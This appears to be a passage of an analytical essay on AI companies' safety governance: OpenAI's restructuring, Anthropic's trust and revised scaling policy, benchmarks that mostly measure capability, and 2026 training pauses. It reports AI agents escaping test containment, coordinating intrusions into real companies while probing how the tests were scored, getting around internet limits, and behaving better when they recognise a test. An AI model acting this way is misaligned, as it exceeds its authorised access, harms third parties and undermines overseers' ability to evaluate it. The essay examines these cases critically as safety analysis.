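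The nonprofit's status as a charity also helped it keep control of the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control, but the nonprofit's charitable status allowed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to object, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with them. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release.

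This safeguard was weak, but it probably did not backfire. The board lost the directors most willing to challenge Altman as a result of using it. However, an ordinary company would have had no such directors, and the attorneys general would have had no comparable say in who controlled it. The new safety committee is hard to judge until it tries to stop something the executives want to release. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes a serious disagreement less likely.

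### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a social purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholder votes.

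Outside investors therefore can't abolish the trust if even one co-founder objects, but it offers much less protection against the co-founders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could together neutralise the trust's powers. That possibility alone could make trustees more cautious about objecting.

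Anthropic's owners gained more reason to resist delaying releases when the company went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, and its market value passed $1 trillion. Each co-founder's stake is worth over $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If a postponed release lowered the share price by 5 percent, each co-founder would lose more than $1 billion. The co-founders might accept that loss because they would still have over $19 billion each, but an employee who had planned to sell shares that month might be less willing.

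Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, is the best evidence that the company will give up sales for safety. It restricted Mythos to selected partners in April 2026 and waited until June to release a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped, but that they had felt they were leading the field at the time. The case therefore doesn't test the trust's powers, which matter most when the trustees and founders disagree.

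### Profit pressure and its effect on policy

Some writers on AI policy argue that structures like these are bound to fail:

- Training a leading model costs so much that only profit-seeking investors and suppliers of computing power can pay for it.
- They will not keep funding a company that might refuse to sell what they paid for.
- The companies that stay at the frontier are therefore those that act as if they were maximising profit, whatever their charters require.

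If this is right, a safety structure survives only until it becomes expensive. That would make it useless, and the same writers give three reasons it could also do harm. Officials who think a company already governs itself well may feel less need for a law. Legislators who start from a company's safety framework may consider only rules that the company would accept. And people who care about safety may join company policy teams instead of a government or an independent group, which means they can't publish a proposal that would seriously hurt the business. The writers make an exception for technical safety research, because companies also want their products to be reliable.

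The failed dismissal of Altman fits the argument well, but Anthropic's dispute with the US military fits it less well. Talks with the Pentagon broke down in February 2026 because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government then designated the company a supply chain risk. A defender of the argument could reply that a principled reputation attracts staff and customers. But if every sacrifice counts as profit-seeking in the long run, nothing a company does could count against the argument.

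There is some evidence that companies steer legislation. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei replied to another critic of the bill by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including its support for SB 53 and for export controls.

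### The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided anything like the promised amount.

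Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it set aside would soon have been a small part of its total, because the promise was for a share of what the company had in mid-2023. If a company's computing power grows fivefold a year, 20 percent of its starting stock is 4 percent of the total after one year and less than 1 percent after two.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a weak safeguard. It published research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one and helped award $10 million in grants to outside researchers, but its closure ended that work early. The team could have backfired only by keeping its researchers from more useful jobs or by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded stronger rules. The first effect was probably small, since Jan Leike, who co-led the team, joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research there. Nobody has good evidence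 about whether the team weakened demand for rules.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened the flow of safety information more directly by asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat to their shares once the press reported it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now rules out agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

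### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI. The framework consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough in biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to introduce matching safeguards. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

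In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework with version 3.0. The table shows the main changes.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched |
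| Less careful rivals | A clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones | Anthropic promises what it expects to achieve alone and recommends the rest to the whole industry |
| Security against hostile governments | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended to the industry |
| Automated AI research | A special safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, at which a model could double the pace of AI progress |
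| Public reporting | Mostly reports on particular models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some internal models, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main stated reason was that it could not make the world safe alone (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This familiar objection to a unilateral pause is a good reason to doubt that stopping alone would help much, but a weaker reason to think it would do harm. In Gan's model, restraint by one company still slows its rivals somewhat.

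Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards later that no single company could provide. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model from the most capable governments.

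Williams and Freund describe another of Anthropic's reasons, which matters more for meta-alignment. The policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such a rule could well backfire by making a company less honest about danger.

The evidence that this happened is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards without being sure that they were necessary, the opposite of what one would expect from the incentive. On 10 February 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, while admitting that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on subjective judgements. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with the higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage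 by the model, although the old threshold would not yet have required one.

The first version of the policy diverted safety staff, as in 1a3orn's story of Alice, by calling for dangerous-capability tests every three months. Anthropic concluded that this schedule made its teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. The correction took 13 months, much less time than the US government took to update its list of dangerous germs. But being able to change its rules quickly also let the company withdraw one that was inconvenient.

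Under the new conditions, Anthropic has to delay if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors are careful, but not if it is in a close race with a careless rival. A delay would be commercially hardest in such a race, and close races are also the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

Many critics had understood the old pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote about it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen, and said he had long recommended escape clauses. A third commenter complained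 that hardly anyone had mentioned the money at stake for Amodei and for Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and decided it was better for the company to admit it wouldn't than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They still worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and that a company's report calling the risk unacceptable will attract far less attention than a halt to its work would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi was harsher, concluding that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments.

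Anthropic's old pledge was a weak safeguard, but it did some good. According to Anthropic, it led the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Laws such as SB 53 later made frameworks compulsory. Removing the pledge took away some protection, but the existing safeguards stayed in place.

### Whether frameworks displaced stronger rules

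A more serious charge is that conditional pledges took the place of a campaign for direct limits on AI. One commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled that around 2023 some people wanted to ask governments to restrict the size of training runs. Most of the field chose instead to build tests that could trigger company commitments. The commenter guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had moved to such plans.

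An employee of METR, an independent group that tests AI models, disputed part of this, saying they thought only two or three of METR's staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs. The commenter responded by listing 14 staff members who had been around the field for years, and the two then argued over what counted as a safety job. Another participant, who had once defended the frameworks, conceded that the commenter's view had held up better than their own.

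Karnofsky replied that governments had shown little interest in conditional rules and even less in slowing AI down immediately. If he is right, the effort spent on frameworks displaced a campaign that would have failed anyway. Another commenter objected that political will partly depends on what AI companies tell the public, and that Amodei's earlier writing had made a pause seem unworthy of consideration. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he now wants laws that limit the speed of development. The frameworks backfired only if a campaign for direct limits had a real chance of succeeding in 2023, and the commenters offered little evidence either way.

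### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting its tests is part of a wider problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure anything other than how capable a model is. They ran dozens of models through ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reduced each model's results to a single capability score. They then measured how strongly these scores correlated with scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

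Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Other benchmarks clearly measured something else. For instance, more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

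Ren and colleagues found that the result could depend on the choice of formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns 70 percent confidence to its answers. A model that answers half its questions correctly and always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that answers 90 percent correctly and always reports 90 percent confidence. But the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. A company could present the improvement as progress on safety even if the model had only learned more facts.

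The study shows that safetywashing would be easy, but it doesn't show how often companies do it. A high correlation also doesn't make a benchmark worthless, since a model that stops repeating medical myths is safer whatever caused the improvement. But developers will pursue capability anyway, so money meant for safety should go to problems that capability won't solve. The correlations can also change. When TruthfulQA appeared in 2021, the largest models did worst on it.

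*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later paper by Ren and several of the same researchers, measures honesty separately from knowledge. The benchmark uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else. A mistaken model can therefore still score as honest. In the paper's tests, larger models knew more but were not more honest.

Another difficulty is that newer models often recognise tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained the model o3 not to break rules covertly. Covert rule-breaking fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in their tests, but the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and they found that this awareness improved its behaviour. Some of the gain may therefore disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests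 more often than the company believes.

Misleading benchmarks are usually just a weak safeguard, but they make AI less safe if they persuade a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back, or if they direct safety funding into work that speeds up AI. The second effect is plausible because alignment techniques such as RLHF have done so much to help sell models, but Ren and colleagues did not measure where safety funding went.

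### Safety tests that led to real intrusions

During an OpenAI test of its AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks in July 2026, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

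Ten days later Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, in which its models had reached the internet during tests and entered real companies' systems without permission, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed mistakes in the test setup. In a letter to Congress it called the incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim it later walked back, according to thezvi. Both explanations can be partly true, since human error gave the models access to real systems, but a model with better judgement might have stopped when it got there.

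These are the clearest cases of a safety measure causing the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent. If the companies hadn't run the tests, the agents would not have broken into those organisations on those days. Laboratories that study dangerous germs create a similar risk, because the germs they keep can escape.

The tests' effect on extinction risk is a separate question. Both companies learned from them that agents would leave a test and work together on an attack, and they learned it before the behaviour could cause a much larger disaster. If they had released the same models without testing, customers' agents might have done similar things with fewer people watching. The tests were probably worth running, but their containment was weak. The trade-off gets worse as models improve, because a single failed test could be catastrophic if people could not shut the model down again.

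The companies responded by tightening containment and stopping some of the tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. This made another intrusion less likely, but for a time outsiders knew less about what the newest models could do.

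### The pauses and delays of 2026

The intrusions also led both Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some training, something Anthropic had stopped promising to do in February. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares Anthropic's pause of several weeks with OpenAI's. The table includes the later delays.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason |
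|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | A review of safeguards after the July intrusion |
| End of August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models for several weeks | The incidents it had disclosed in July |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access |
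| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, moved to January 2027 | Higher safety and security standards, with no incident behind the decision |

The shelved release is the best example of a safeguard that worked. According to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI tested the model, found a fault and did not release it. The pauses were less clearly successful. OpenAI resumed its largest run at the end of August, and on 20 September another agent escaped its limits, so the first round of repairs was not enough. OpenAI said it would restart the suspended work only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

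These decisions are evidence against the prediction that a company under commercial pressure will never pause. Anthropic paused after dropping its written pledge, which suggests that such pledges matter less than both sides of the argument over version 3.0 assumed. However, most of the pauses followed embarrassing incidents that the company had already made public, and a written pledge is most valuable when only the company knows about the danger.

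Anthropic's November delay is more impressive in this respect because no incident forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed work on its next AI model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry whose American leaders are often only a few months apart.

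The delay is small relative to the company's pace. NPR cites a November METR assessment that found Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping its researchers. At double speed, even after a complete six-week halt, the company would be back on its old trend within six weeks of resuming work, and Anthropic postponed only part of its work.

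A doubled pace is also close to the threshold for automated research in version 3.0. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written and human-reviewed Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy just before the share sale. If that was the part on automated research, the policy called for security projects, closer monitoring and outside review, but not a halt.

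The pauses are the first direct evidence on the dangers that opponents of a general pause describe, but they were too short to reveal much. If computing power grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 6 percent in two weeks and 20 percent in six, so no large overhang could build up. No careless rival clearly overtook the companies that stopped, though OpenAI and Anthropic paused at around the same time, which reduced what each stood to lose by stopping.

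### Who checks the companies

Anthropic still largely evaluates its own safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) declared one safety goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good as outside participants at finding ways past Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result. It may have met the goal, but outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust.

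Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators, who are meant to have nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting them and has since begun working with them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and the White House accord recommended similar steps to the industry. METR, an outside evaluator, has already shown some independence by questioning the methods of an Anthropic risk report, although it agreed that the risk was low.

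Evaluators who see internal work could have noticed the July intrusions sooner, or objected when a company changed a threshold. But they need the company's invitation and can't stop a training run. Depending on the company for access may also make them reluctant to criticise it, and their presence could then reassure legislators without making anything safer. Amodei now wants a law that would require companies to admit evaluators and would allow regulators to block the training or release of a model with unacceptable risks.

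On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. This promise is broader than anything in version 3.0. In a close race with a careless rival, keeping it would depend entirely on the people running the company.
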